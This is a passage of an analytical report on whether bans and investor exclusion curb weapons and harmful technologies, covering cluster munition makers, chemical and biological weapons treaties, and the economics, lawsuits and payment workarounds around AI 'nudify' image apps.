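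Recent returns on defence shares are even harder to interpret. A Morningstar analyst quoted by IPE says the shares returned 320% over ten years, against 198% for shares worldwide. Most of the gain came after the war in Ukraine began, so new orders explain it better than a shortage of willing investors does. The gains also mean that pension funds give up more money when they refuse to invest.

The model covers only shares. A small company that cannot get a loan, insurance or a bank account may have to stop production whatever its share price. Divestment can also damage a company's reputation with buyers of its other products. These effects could be much larger than those in the table, and Hanwha's case suggests that reputational damage mattered.

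### Textron's missing orders

Textron's Sensor Fuzed Weapon, also known as the CBU-105, is a bomb that releases 40 small warheads with sensors for finding vehicles. According to PAX, the company had supplied more than 7,900 by 2014, mainly to the US Air Force. But the United States last budgeted for new cluster munitions in 2007, so Textron came to depend on exports. It announced a $257 million order from India in 2011.

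At first, American policy probably helped Textron. From 2008 the United States allowed exports only of cluster munitions with a dud rate below 1%, and it said only Textron's CBU-105 met that standard. *Textron to Halt Cluster Bomb Production* (Abramson and Jensen, 2016) lists seven governments that agreed to buy the weapon, including Saudi Arabia.

Saudi Arabia used the weapon in Yemen in 2015, and Human Rights Watch found several cases in which the warheads had failed to disperse or explode. In May 2016 the Obama administration suspended cluster munition transfers to Saudi Arabia. In June the House of Representatives voted 216 to 204 to reject an amendment that would have made the suspension harder to reverse. In July peace groups protested outside Textron's plant in Massachusetts.

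Textron announced its exit on 30 August. In a filing with the American financial regulator, it blamed "reduced orders" and difficulty getting the government and Congress to approve sales in the "current political environment". It planned to end production by March 2017 and made its last delivery in the second quarter of that year.

Both reasons Textron gave in the filing concern customers. It was receiving fewer orders and could not count on permission to fill any new ones. The filing is good evidence because a company can face legal penalties for misleading its shareholders, but it is not conclusive because Textron had little reason to admit that its products embarrassed some of them.

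PAX had named Textron in every report since 2009 and presented the company's exit from cluster munition production as a success for the campaign. Yet Stop Explosive Investments reported that financial institutions still had nearly $25 billion invested in Textron and its supplier Orbital ATK in 2016. That figure covers all of both companies' business, not just cluster munitions, but it shows that investors had not deserted them. Textron kept making the weapons through seven years of public criticism, then stopped within months of losing Saudi sales.

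Campaigners still deserve some of the credit. The suspension followed Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International reports documenting the strikes in Yemen, and without those reports the administration might have let the sales continue. This is evidence that public pressure can close an export market, but it does not show that pressure on banks had a separate effect.

Orbital ATK's exit is even weaker evidence that investors' withdrawal ended production. The company, formerly the mine maker Alliant Techsystems, made a rocket motor used only in Textron's weapon, so it lost its only customer for the part. It made its last delivery in 2016, then wrote to tell PAX and several investors. Orbital ATK apparently wanted to get off the exclusion lists, but it would have stopped making the motor anyway.

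Textron continued some related work. In 2018 it had contracts to help maintain American stocks and support test flights in India, so PAX kept listing its investors. But the loss of this American supplier limited at least one government that had never joined the treaty. Yang's *Bombs Excluded from the KF-21* reports that South Korea had planned to fit Textron's bomb to the KF-21, its new fighter aircraft, and had to drop the idea after the company gave notice that production was ending.

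### Other exits on PAX's list

PAX names six companies that stopped making cluster munitions between 2009 and 2018. They are Textron, Orbital ATK, Lockheed Martin and L-3 Communications in the United States, Roketsan in Turkey, and Singapore Technologies Engineering. PAX later added Hanwha and Israel's Elbit Systems. The list is a weak measure of production because a company could come off PAX's register of producers if researchers no longer found any investor with a financial link to it. PAX gives no reasons for most of the exits.

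Lockheed Martin probably lost little by ending its cluster munition production. It makes the US Army's guided rockets, some of which used to scatter bomblets. The Cluster Munition Coalition describes a replacement warhead, in production since 2015, that contains 160,000 tungsten fragments and no explosive submunitions. The Army still wanted a rocket that could hit a wide area, so it directed and paid for the development of a substitute.

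Singapore Technologies Engineering provides the best evidence for PAX's view. The company announced in 2015 that it would no longer design, produce or sell cluster munitions or antipersonnel mines. Its president, Tan Pheng Hock, told PAX that it made the decision partly because "we often get asked by the investment community" about the subject. Singapore is not a treaty member, and the company was its only manufacturer of cluster munitions. Monitors have reported no sign of new production there since. But Singapore's armed forces may not have wanted any more of the weapons, in which case investors may have persuaded the company to give up a product that was no longer selling.

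A Romanian company, AEROTEH, told monitors in 2023 that it had decided in 2008 to stay out of cluster munitions, and its shareholders voted in 2022 to stop manufacturing arms. Romania nevertheless appears among the countries with evidence of new production in 2026. Another company may have taken the work, but details of the production are not public.

### How Hanwha left and the factory stayed

Hanwha is a better test because its main customer still wanted cluster munitions. South Korea says its security situation prevents it from joining the treaty, and its army was developing new cluster munitions for its rocket launchers. Hanwha also kept developing them after Norway excluded it from investment. PAX's 2018 profile of Hanwha, based partly on the company's advertising, mentions a patent application for a new submunition.

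In July 2020 Hanwha announced that it would move its cluster munitions business into a separate company, Korea Defense Industry (KDI). Hwang's *Hanwha Co., Ltd. Spins Off Dispersed Munitions Business in Defense Sector* reports that Hanwha expected this to remove uncertainty over international standards, at a time when investors were paying more attention to companies' social and environmental records. Hanwha first planned to keep KDI as a subsidiary, then decided to sell it because the connection was hurting Hanwha's overseas sales. Hwang's *Kim Dong-kwan Accelerates ESG Management* reports that the group was trying to expand in solar power, and that its solar company had tried to do business with Dutch financial firms in 2018 and given up.

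Pressure from investors probably did make Hanwha leave cluster munition production. It seems to have worked because a small weapons business was getting in the way of the group's larger lawful ones. The cost-of-capital model leaves out this effect on other businesses, which may be a conglomerate's strongest reason to care about an exclusion list.

The factory stayed open. Hanwha sold 312,000 of KDI's 400,000 shares for 7.8 billion won to a company set up mainly by the employees who were moving to KDI. It planned to give the remaining shares to those employees, about 220 people, as part of their compensation. Park gives these figures in *Hanwha Co., Ltd. Sells Stake in Cluster Munitions Business (Comprehensive)*. They value the whole business at 10 billion won, or roughly $9 million. The price may have been low because few respectable buyers wanted the business, or because Hanwha wanted to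 treat its staff well.

Norway's Council on Ethics confirmed by email that Hanwha had sold its stake, and in May 2021 it recommended readmitting the company. Its *Recommendation to revoke the exclusion of Hanwha Corp* (2021) states that KDI had taken over production. The Norwegian pension company KLP took Hanwha back in 2025 for the same reason (*Decision to re-include companies*, 2025). Both institutions followed their rules, because an investor in Hanwha no longer profits from the weapon. But PAX also counts Hanwha among the companies that stopped, and a reader of that list could easily conclude that South Korea was making fewer cluster munitions.

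South Korea's defence ministry confirmed that a contractor had made cluster munitions in 2024, but did not name the type. By 2023 the industry expected domestically developed cluster munitions to bring in about 1.5 trillion won, according to Yang's *Will the 'USFK Cluster Munitions' Support Ukraine?*. The South Korean outlet Bizhankook reports that KDI and Poongsan, another manufacturer, have received many foreign enquiries. KDI also displayed the ADAM mine, so its owners are offering other controversial weapons.

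The sale moved cluster munition production from Hanwha to KDI, another owner in the same country. KDI may find it harder to borrow or recruit than Hanwha did, which may slow the development of its products. Nobody seems to have compared KDI's research spending with what Hanwha spent on the same work before the sale.

### Israel's contract with the United States

Something similar happened in Israel, except that the new owner was the government. A state-owned company, IMI Systems, had developed an artillery shell called the M999, and the US military began testing it in 2017. The private company Elbit bought IMI in 2018. Investors in treaty countries objected, and Elbit cancelled the M999 and promised to make no cluster munitions. Elbit confirmed its exit in October 2020, and Israel seemed to have no manufacturer left.

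The government had meanwhile created another state-owned arms company, Tomer, with no such restriction. The US Army adopted the M999 design as the XM1208, and in September 2025 the Pentagon awarded Tomer a three-year contract to produce it, without competition. The Intercept's *Pentagon Inks Massive $200 Million Deal to Buy Controversial Cluster Weapons* (2026) puts the contract's value at $210 million and found no larger Pentagon purchase from an Israeli company in 18 years of records.

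The contract is worth about $70 million a year to Tomer, which had recently recorded annual sales of $173 million. Tomer pays half its profit as a dividend to its sole owner, the Israeli government. It has no private shareholders who could sell, and being on an exclusion list can do little harm to a company with one owner and such a large customer. Banks could still refuse to lend to it, but a government can provide the money itself.

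Investors persuaded Elbit, a profitable private company, to give up a new design that the U.S. military was already testing, but the design survived because two governments wanted it. The interruption may have delayed the American purchase, but the Army's slow procurement could equally account for the eight years between the first tests and the contract. Elbit may not have stopped its involvement completely, since a 2024 Army publication lists it as a production partner. Neither Elbit nor the Army answered The Intercept's questions about this.

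Human Rights Watch argues in *US* (2026) that the purchase further weakens the stigma against cluster munitions. The United States had not used them in its own operations since 2009.

### Designs that the treaty allows

Manufacturers can also keep their investors by changing the weapon. The convention exempts a weapon with fewer than ten explosive submunitions if each one weighs more than four kilograms, can detect and attack a single target, and has electronic devices to destroy itself and to switch itself off if it fails to explode.

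Two European artillery shells, the German SMArt 155 and the Franco-Swedish BONUS, qualify for the treaty's exemption. Each releases two submunitions that search for armoured vehicles as they fall. Work on both began well before the treaty, so the exemption protected existing designs that member governments wanted to keep, much as the wording of the laser protocol did. Engineers can also learn from the exemption which features a new weapon needs if they want to sell it to treaty members. Textron's bomb uses a similar idea, but the treaty bans it because it has 40 warheads and each is too light.

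The American rule of 2008 encouraged a different kind of improvement, better fuses, because it set a maximum failure rate of 1% without limiting the number or weight of the bomblets. Inspectors can check reliability much less easily than weight or number, since weapons tend to fail more often in battle than in tests. The maker of Israel's M85 bomblet claimed a rate of hazardous duds below 0.1%, but Norwegian People's Aid, a clearance organisation, found that about 10% had failed to explode in Lebanon in 2006.

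The XM1208 follows the American rule. Each shell releases nine bomblets, just under the treaty's limit, and each bomblet scatters 1,200 pieces of tungsten. The treaty would still ban the shell because it attacks an area instead of a single target. Responsible Statecraft quotes an Army notice that describes the shell's purpose as engaging "imprecisely located enemies within an area". Elbit itself had described the M999 as a weapon that the treaty prohibits.

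The US Army has budgeted more than $600 million for 2022 to 2029 to develop replacements for its old cluster shells, almost three times the value of the Tomer contract. Restrictions on older cluster munitions therefore created paid work for weapons designers, some of it on lawful alternatives and some on new cluster munitions that the United States considers acceptable.

### Producers in 2026

The number of countries producing cluster munitions changed very little while investors were withdrawing. At least 35 countries have developed or produced the weapons since the Second World War. All those that have stopped, except Argentina, are parties to the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Six parties, including Britain and Germany, have reported no factory conversions or closures, most likely because production ended before they joined, so for them the treaty mostly confirmed an earlier decision.

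The list of current or potential producers grew from 17 countries to 18 in 2026, but not because of a new factory. Ukraine was added after monitors re-examined evidence that it had tested a missile with a cluster warhead in 2019, according to Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026).

Evidence of actual production has grown faster. The 2025 edition of the Cluster Munition Monitor found signs of it in four countries: Iran, Myanmar, North Korea and South Korea. According to Human Rights Watch (2026), the 2026 edition found them in nine: China, India, Israel, Myanmar, North Korea, Poland, Romania, Russia and South Korea. Part of the increase may come from better information, since the 2025 edition had reported suspected but unconfirmed production in India. Israel, Poland and Romania are stronger evidence of a real increase, because all three had indicated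 a year earlier that they were not producing.

All nine are outside the treaty, and none depends entirely on private investors. Mines Action Canada (2026) also reports evidence that the United States intends to make cluster munitions again. The Army has asked for bids to build the XM1208 domestically, with a minimum capacity of 30,000 shells a year. A publicly traded company that won the contract would risk exclusion by investors, but it could follow Hanwha and put the factory in a separate company.

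## How the chemical industry was converted, and which programmes stayed secret

A factory that assembles cluster bombs has few other uses, so outsiders can usually tell when it has closed. But chemical weapons came from an industry that also makes medicines, pesticides and plastics, with many of the same raw materials and much of the same equipment. No government wanted to close that industry, so a ban had to stop orders for weapons while the chemists, plants and suppliers who could fill them stayed in business.

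Every industrial country still had the means to move nerve-agent development into secret programmes, and a government that wanted to cheat could employ its own chemists and be its own customer. Development could therefore continue with hardly any lawful customers left, although demand-pull theory would predict a steep fall.

### A ban on purposes

The negotiators could not simply list forbidden substances. Chlorine purifies drinking water, but armies used it as a weapon in 1915, and *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) mentions a chlorine attack on the Syrian town of Douma in April 2018. It would have been absurd to ban chlorine itself, but it would have remained available as a weapon if the negotiators had banned only nerve agents.

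The treaty instead treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds a type and amount that fit that purpose. Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine and protection against toxic chemicals, according to the treaty text published by NACWC, India's national authority for the convention.

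Under this rule, the same drum of solvent can be legal in a paint factory and illegal in an arsenal. The rule also covers poisons not yet invented, so a chemist cannot evade it by altering a molecule, as makers of legal highs could in Britain before 2016.

The drawback is that someone inspecting a plant can measure what is in a tank but not what the owner intends to do with it. The negotiators therefore added lists of chemicals that deserve particular attention, with limits on quantities and a system of inspections.

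### Schedules, limits and inspections

OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), a background paper by the treaty's inspectorate, describes three such lists, called schedules. UK government guidance (2016) gives the amount of a chemical a plant can handle before the plant becomes subject to inspection.

| | Chemicals covered | Peaceful uses | Civilian plants open to inspection |
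|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Developed or used mainly as weapons | Few or none | Every declared production facility |
| Schedule 2 | Useful for making weapons, not produced in bulk | Some | Those above a yearly threshold, as low as 10 kg for the most sensitive |
| Schedule 3 | Useful for making weapons, produced in bulk | Many | Those above a much higher threshold |

The general purpose criterion bans any toxic chemical as a weapon, whether or not it appears on a schedule. The schedules determine only how closely inspectors watch a chemical, so a plant may be able to handle a new, unscheduled nerve agent without reporting it.

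Each member country may keep up to one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals for research, medicine and protection. Most production must take place at a single small facility. A government can approve one other site to make up to 10 kilograms a year for protective work, and can let research or medical facilities make up to 10 kilograms each. A research or medical laboratory that makes less than 100 grams a year does not have to declare it.

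These allowances are justified because nobody can properly test a gas mask or an antidote without the poison. They also keep some weapons chemistry lawful, and a few people in many countries stay familiar with it. A development ban like this reduces expertise but doesn't try to eliminate it.

By the end of August 2025, OPCW had carried out 4,891 industry inspections, roughly 170 a year since the treaty took effect, in more than 80 countries. It also monitors trade, and members may not trade Schedule 1 or Schedule 2 chemicals with countries outside the treaty. If one member seriously suspects another of cheating, it can demand a "challenge inspection" at short notice. The suspected country cannot refuse, although three-quarters of OPCW's Executive Council can block the request. When OPCW wrote its paper, no member had demanded one.

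### Why chemical companies wanted the treaty

American senators were apparently surprised in 1997 to find the chemical industry lobbying for ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention. An executive of the Chemical Manufacturers Association described their reaction in a speech reported by the Federation of American Scientists. According to the report, commercial companies did not make chemical weapons, although they made products that someone could misuse. The treaty would bring them new paperwork and foreign inspectors but cost them almost no sales.

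The association's 193 members had more than 90% of the country's capacity to make basic chemicals, according to FAS's *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*, and the association had supported a treaty for over a decade. Associations representing drug companies, biotechnology companies and smaller chemical firms also wanted the Senate to ratify. FAS was gathering material in favour of the treaty, so its pages probably understate the opposition. Some opponents said that small businesses would suffer, but the main small-business federation said the claim that it opposed the treaty was "100% incorrect".

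The companies had more to fear from the United States staying outside the treaty, because the trade restrictions would then have applied to American firms. In a letter quoted in FAS's *Business backs the CWC*, the association's president, Fred Webber, told a senator that the industry exported $60 billion of goods and stood to lose "hundreds of millions" in overseas sales. A loss of $600 million would have been only 1% of those exports, but probably still far more than any of these companies could have hoped to earn from nerve gas.

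The chemical treaty closed the market for a weapon, but it also threatened the access of companies in non-member countries to a much larger market for ordinary goods. Companies that had never made a weapon therefore had a commercial reason to want their governments to join. The mine and cluster munition treaties closed only the market for the weapon, so they gave manufacturers no comparable incentive.

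Stigma also mattered. Iraq used gas extensively in its war with Iran in the 1980s, and European companies had helped to build a suspected chemical weapons plant at Rabta in Libya. In 1990 a West German court sentenced the head of one of them, Imhausen-Chemie, to five years in prison. The world's chemical manufacturers had met representatives of about 70 governments in Australia in 1989 and declared their support for a ban. *Chemical Makers Back Effort on Arms*, in the Los Angeles Times, quotes Australia's chief industry delegate as saying that the global industry had never before "made a statement on anything".

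The US Army ran into the same attitude in 1990. It was making a new type of nerve gas shell, and the two American companies that produced one of the ingredients, Mobay and Occidental Chemical, refused to sell to the Army. Officials considered forcing them to supply it. That summer the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop producing chemical weapons, which ended the dispute.

This is unusually good evidence that respectable suppliers can obstruct even a government, since the Army had the money and the legal right to make the shells. The obstruction might not have lasted, because a government can build its own plant to make a missing ingredient. The source of the companies' reluctance is also unclear. *Civil Society, Chemical Industry and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Trapp, 2012) credits civil society with a very important role in shaping the rules against chemical weapons,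 so the firms may have been responding partly to years of campaigning.

### Rehearsing the inspections

Inspections worried the companies more than the ban did. An inspector checking that a reactor is not producing a nerve agent may also learn how the company makes its most profitable drug. Before the 1989 meeting, the major producers were divided over the proposed inspections, and protecting industrial secrets was one of the main difficulties in the negotiations.

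Governments and companies dealt with this by holding trial inspections. The American association held seven full trials at chemical facilities, according to FAS's *Industry, business support CWC*. Australia also submitted the results of a trial at a civilian plant in February 1992, according to a United Nations list of negotiating documents, which also includes an Australian survey of the country's chemical industry. The trials showed companies what an inspector would need to see and showed negotiators which demands a working factory could not meet.

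The industry then helped write the rules on inspections and confidential business information. Under the treaty's managed access rules, a company can cover equipment or withhold a document during a challenge inspection if it makes a reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' question in another way. A separate annex governs what the OPCW may do with the information it collects.

Such concessions could help a cheat, who has the same right to cover a machine as an honest manufacturer. But without them there might have been no routine inspection of civilian plants. Companies were also more willing to accept inspectors because they had little to hide about weapons, and because a clean inspection could protect them from the kind of suspicion that had fallen on Libya's suppliers.

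### Closing and converting the plants

Governments had to declare every plant that had made chemical weapons since 1 January 1946, including those that had closed long before the treaty. According to OPCW's *Destruction of Chemical Weapons Production Facilities and Its Verification*, the declaration must include the names of the plant's owners and of every company that had operated it since that date, so a firm could not hide its past work for an army from the inspectors.

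Fourteen countries had declared 97 chemical weapons production facilities by August 2025. Thirteen of the countries had destroyed 74 facilities in total, and five had converted the other 23 to peaceful use. Syria declared 27 facilities and destroyed them all (OPCW, *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme*, 2026). The other countries therefore converted about a third of their 70 declared facilities.

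The treaty's fifth article, reproduced on the website Lewik, lets a member ask to convert a plant only "in exceptional cases of compelling need". The Executive Council makes a recommendation and the full conference of members decides. If they approve, the owner must destroy the specialised equipment and remove the features that distinguish the building from a commercial plant, so that it would be no easier to turn back to weapons production than an ordinary factory. Inspectors keep a right of access for ten years after OPCW certifies the conversion, and the Executive Council can extend the monitoring. Seven of the 23 converted plants were still under monitoring when NACWC published its summary.

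Governments pay for conversion and for OPCW's checks on destruction, according to NACWC's *Information About the Convention*. Some may have preferred conversion because it preserved jobs and useful buildings. Russia converted more facilities than any other country. One was at the Khimprom works in Novocheboksarsk, which had made the nerve agent VX for the Soviet army from 1972 until 1987. Khimprom also made civilian chemicals, and much of the town depended on it. Russia asked to keep the weapons buildings for lawful production, and the convention's other members agreed. Khimprom continued as a commercial chemical company.

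Converting Khimprom ended its capacity to make nerve agent by the tonne, but the staff kept their knowledge. The conversion could have only a limited effect on invention, because the Soviet Union developed new agents in research institutes.

Destroying the weapons took much longer than the negotiators had planned. Members were supposed to finish within ten years, with one possible extension. OPCW (2023) announced on 7 July 2023, 26 years after the treaty took effect, that the United States had destroyed the last munition from any declared stockpile, at a plant in Kentucky. Eight countries had destroyed a total of 72,304 tonnes, more than half of it Russian. The announcement covered only what governments had declared, and OPCW already knew that Syria's declaration was incomplete.

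### The nerve agents Russia did not declare

The Soviet Union was developing a new family of nerve agents, later known in the West as Novichoks, while its diplomats were negotiating the treaty. The work began in the early 1970s at a state research institute in Moscow with branches in other cities, including Shikhany, a closed military town on the Volga. It continued after the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced in 1987 that his country had stopped making chemical weapons. It is uncertain how much the institute produced, because Russia has never declared any Novichoks.

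Foreign intelligence agencies may have known something about the programme, but the public learned of it from Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist on its staff whose job was to keep foreign spies from detecting the institute's work. In September 1992 he and another chemist, Lev Fedorov, described the programme in the newspaper *Moscow News*. Mirzayanov later wrote that one aim had been to produce weapons that a treaty inspector would not recognise. The security service arrested him in October 1992, and Russia signed the treaty in January 1993. Prosecutors dropped the case in 1994.

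Russia ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, declared about 40,000 tonnes of older chemical weapons and had destroyed them all by September 2017. Six months later, someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. The OPCW's laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the poison, which belonged to the newer Novichok family of nerve agents. The British government said that Russia had made and stored small quantities of these agents within the previous decade. Russia denies having had such a programme.

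The treaty's members responded by amending the schedules in 2019. According to OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022), this was the first change since the treaty took effect, and it added three families of chemicals and one individual chemical to Schedule 1. Using these chemicals as weapons was already illegal, but governments now also had to declare making them, even in small amounts for protective research. The amendment came 27 years after Mirzayanov's article, partly because governments were reluctant to publish a list from which others could learn which substances to study.

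The Russian case does not clearly show whether bans suppress innovation. The main inventions came before January 1993, and until then no treaty banned the development of chemical weapons, so they are not evidence that a development ban failed. However, the government was pursuing new designs while it negotiated to outlaw them. Work after 1997 would be a direct violation, but what outsiders know about it concerns possession and use, which require no new invention from chemists who already know how to make a poison.

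### Syria's incomplete declaration

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, a few weeks after a sarin attack on Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus, killed an estimated 1,400 people. It joined because the United States was threatening air strikes, not because its military had little demand for the weapons. Foreign ships removed more than 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals for destruction by other countries, and for a time the operation looked like a great success.

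The Syrian programme centred on a state body, the Scientific Studies and Research Centre, which had sites at Barzah and Jamrayah near Damascus. From 2014 the OPCW found gaps in Syria's declarations. It opened 26 issues and had resolved only seven by May 2026. The others involved potentially large quantities of undeclared agents and munitions. In 2017 Syrian forces used sarin against the town of Khan Shaykhun, so the government must have kept some of its stock or made more. OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights in April 2021, as the Washington think tank FDD (2025) recounts.

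Inspectors knew that Syria's declaration was wrong, but for more than ten years they could not establish what was missing. After rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, the new government opened sites and arranged interviews with former weapons experts. OPCW (2025) then stated that it had "no doubt" that the old authorities had continuously tried to mislead it. Besides the 26 declared locations, more than 100 others may have been connected to chemical weapons.

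The main discovery came in May 2026, when a team visited undeclared locations on the northern coast and in central Syria. Syrian teams working with the inspectors found more than 70 rockets and aerial bombs, and ingredients for sarin, according to The New Arab's *Remnants of Assad's chemical weapons program recovered*. Some of the rockets were the type used at Ghouta. By June the government had arranged 32 inspector visits and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents, its ambassador said in Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026).

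Syria then amended its declaration to add a production facility, two storage facilities, empty munitions and a newly discovered chemical used in making nerve agents, according to the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026), a transcript of a Security Council meeting that September. The new facility brings the number of production facilities declared worldwide to 98. In August, inspectors had watched the destruction of 42 bombs, the first Syrian chemical munitions that the OPCW had verified as destroyed since 2014.

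A full account of Syria's hidden programme may never emerge. France told the Security Council that the finds were "only just beginning" to reveal its extent. Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, told Flatoff that he did not expect a completely accurate declaration, partly because Israeli air strikes had complicated the search. Seventy-five undeclared cylinders disappeared from a location near Aleppo, and the Syrian army is investigating. A secret stock can become more dangerous when the government that hid it falls, because nobody outside that government has a list of what should be there.

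These finds are better evidence of concealment than of invention, because the munitions are of types that Syria had before or soon after it joined, and nobody has reported a new design. A small government fighting a civil war may have had no use for research once it had working weapons. The ban and the destruction of declared plants probably reduced the programme, since 1,300 tonnes of chemicals were gone and the undeclared remainder found so far is much smaller. But they did not end it while Assad still wanted the weapons.

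### The Soviet biological programme

The best evidence that a state can expand research after a ban comes from biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It prohibits developing, producing and stockpiling these weapons, but the ban depends on purpose, so members can still work on vaccines and other protection. Unlike the chemical treaty, it has no inspectorate. The Soviet Union helped negotiate the convention and was among the first to join.

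At about the same time, Soviet leaders approved a large new biological weapons programme. Much of the research went to Biopreparat, an organisation founded in the early 1970s that officially developed medicines and vaccines for civilians. It did make some lawful products, which gave its laboratories a reason to exist. The army also ran its own institutes. Former insiders estimate that the programme employed about 60,000 people at dozens of sites by the late 1980s. By that measure, it was probably the largest biological weapons programme any country has run.

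The first public clue came in April 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found that plausible. Western governments learned much more in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. Ken Alibek, the organisation's deputy head, left for the United States in 1992. President Boris Yeltsin admitted that year that the programme had continued in violation of the treaty. British and American teams visited several civilian sites, but Russia never opened its main military ones.

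The Soviet biological weapons programme grew under a treaty that already prohibited it, and its research included attempts to make diseases harder to treat. Sceptics who think governments give up only weapons they no longer want struggle to explain why the Soviet Union joined. It may have expected to gain from a ban that others obeyed, particularly one without inspections. Some of its officials seem to have believed that the United States was cheating too, although President Richard Nixon had ended the American offensive programme in 1969.

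A similar expansion might have happened without the treaty, perhaps more openly, because genetic engineering was developing quickly in the 1970s and Soviet scientists had persuaded their leaders that the country was falling behind. The ban clearly did affect how the work was organised, since a government that could not admit to a weapons programme had good reason to put much of it inside a civilian industry.

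### Governments that needed no market

None of these programmes depended on lenders, shareholders or any customer except the state. A government that fears a rival or its own population can keep a laboratory open for decades without selling anything, so the profit threshold in Acemoglu and Linn's model does not apply to it.

Most commercial firms behaved differently. The exceptions included Imhausen-Chemie, which took the risk because Libya was willing to pay, and several other Western companies that supplied Iraq in the 1980s. Most of that trade predated the treaty, when export controls were weak and many of the goods were lawful to sell. Since 1997 no large chemical company is known to have developed a chemical weapon for sale. Companies might have stayed away even without the treaty, because they had so little of this business to begin with. Mobay and Occidental had turned down the US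 Army three years before any government signed. The treaty made it easier for companies to keep refusing and gave them a reason to want their competitors inspected too.

The secret programmes also suffered when the state, their only customer, ran short of money. After the Soviet Union collapsed, scientists at the weapons institutes went unpaid for months, and many left. In 1995 a Russian banker, Ivan Kivelidi, died after someone put a nerve agent on his telephone. A chemist from the Shikhany branch of the Moscow institute admitted to investigators that he had sold some of the poison. Buyers who wanted only enough to kill one man were far too small a market to fund a research programme.

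## What existing bans on selling AI capabilities have done

Most AI capabilities reach the public through private companies that need paying customers, so a ban on selling one should matter more to its developers than a weapons treaty mattered to the Soviet Union or Syria. The several bans that now exist resemble Britain's 2016 drug law more than a disarmament treaty, because they mostly restrict what companies may offer and leave the underlying research lawful. The best documented are those on apps that make fake nude images.

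### How nude-image apps make money

"Nudify" services turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a realistic nude or sexual image, usually without that person's consent. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) found 181 websites that could do this. Visitors typically get a few free images, then buy credits or a subscription, often for $10 to $20 a month. Some services charge as little as $1 a picture, and many pay commission to people who bring in customers. One site claims to have paid more than $2.6 million in commission at rates of up to 40%, which would mean these promoters generated at least $6.5 million in sales.

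Revenue for the whole trade is harder to establish. In *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, Lakatos and Mantzarlis reviewed 85 sites in 2025 and made what they believe was the first estimate of total revenue, as much as $36 million a year. The sites still had mainstream suppliers. Amazon or Cloudflare appeared to provide hosting or content delivery for 62 of the 85, and 53 let customers sign in with a Google account. Indicator's *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers* counted more than 25,000 such ads on Meta's platforms in 2025, although Meta had promised in June to crack down on them.

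Traffic has probably grown, but the available counts cover different sites and do not form a single series.

| Period | Sites counted | Traffic |
|---|---|---|
| One month in 2023 | 34 providers | 24 million unique visitors |
| January to June 2024 | Sites that San Francisco sued | Over 200 million visits, or 33 million a month |
| October 2025 | Ten leading sites | Over 10 million visits |
| December 2025 to February 2026 | Ten leading sites on a broader list | 161 million visits, or 54 million a month |
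| October 2026 | Leading sites before the EU ban | Over 38 million visits |

The 2024 figure comes from the Los Angeles Times' *AI-powered deepfake nude websites are targeted by San Francisco city attorney's lawsuit* (2024). The high figure for last winter comes from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which also counted face-swapping and general image-editing sites that lacked safeguards. Its full list of 181 sites drew about 40 million unique visitors a month, more than the 34 providers had in 2023, but the average per site fell from about 700,000 to 220,000. New sellers kept entering the market even as it became more crowded.

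### Lawsuits and payment cut-offs

In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the owners of 16 of the most visited AI nudifier sites. *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (San Francisco City Attorney, 2025) reports that one company, Briver, paid $100,000 and accepted a permanent ban on running such sites. Some firms that register web addresses helped take sites down. By February 2026 the suit covered 22 sites, and 11 had shut down, "at least in California", Chiu said in *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers* (Mantzarlis, 2026). The city had settled with two defendants and expected to win by default against at least three others.

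The lawsuit removed some sellers, but their customers had plenty of alternatives. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* found that visits to ten leading sites rose 4% in the six months to October 2025. One of them, Clothoff, received 1.98 million visits that October, more than twice its earlier monthly average. At the start of that month, Italy's data protection authority had barred it from processing Italian users' data, according to MLex's *Clothoff fake nudity AI tool banned from using Italian users' personal data* (2025). Traffic might have grown faster without the lawsuit, but there is no comparison group to test this.

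Site operators make themselves hard to sue. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found groups of sites with the same owners, who could lose one web address and carry on at another. One of the busiest sites was registered as a company in England and Belize, but its terms of service specified Estonian law.

They have also found ways around the payment companies, which 47 American attorneys general urged in 2025 to stop serving the trade. Some sites display a familiar card checkout but pass the money through a cryptocurrency firm. Others accept Telegram Stars, a currency that users of the messaging app can buy through Apple or Google. One site recruited people to collect payments through their personal accounts, advertising earnings of $1,000 to $5,000 a month. These arrangements must add to the operators' costs, but competition has still pushed prices down.

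Pressure on model suppliers had a similar result. Civitai, a website where people share image-generating models, tightened its rules on 23 April 2025. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) reports a mass migration to another site, CivArchive, the next day. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that users also copied more than 5,000 models to the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Of the 23,947 harmful models identified in *Monet*, about 12% remained available after their original host banned them. The sample would exclude models that disappeared everywhere, so this figure doesn't show what share of banned models survived. The paper's definition of harm also includes copyright infringement and violent images.

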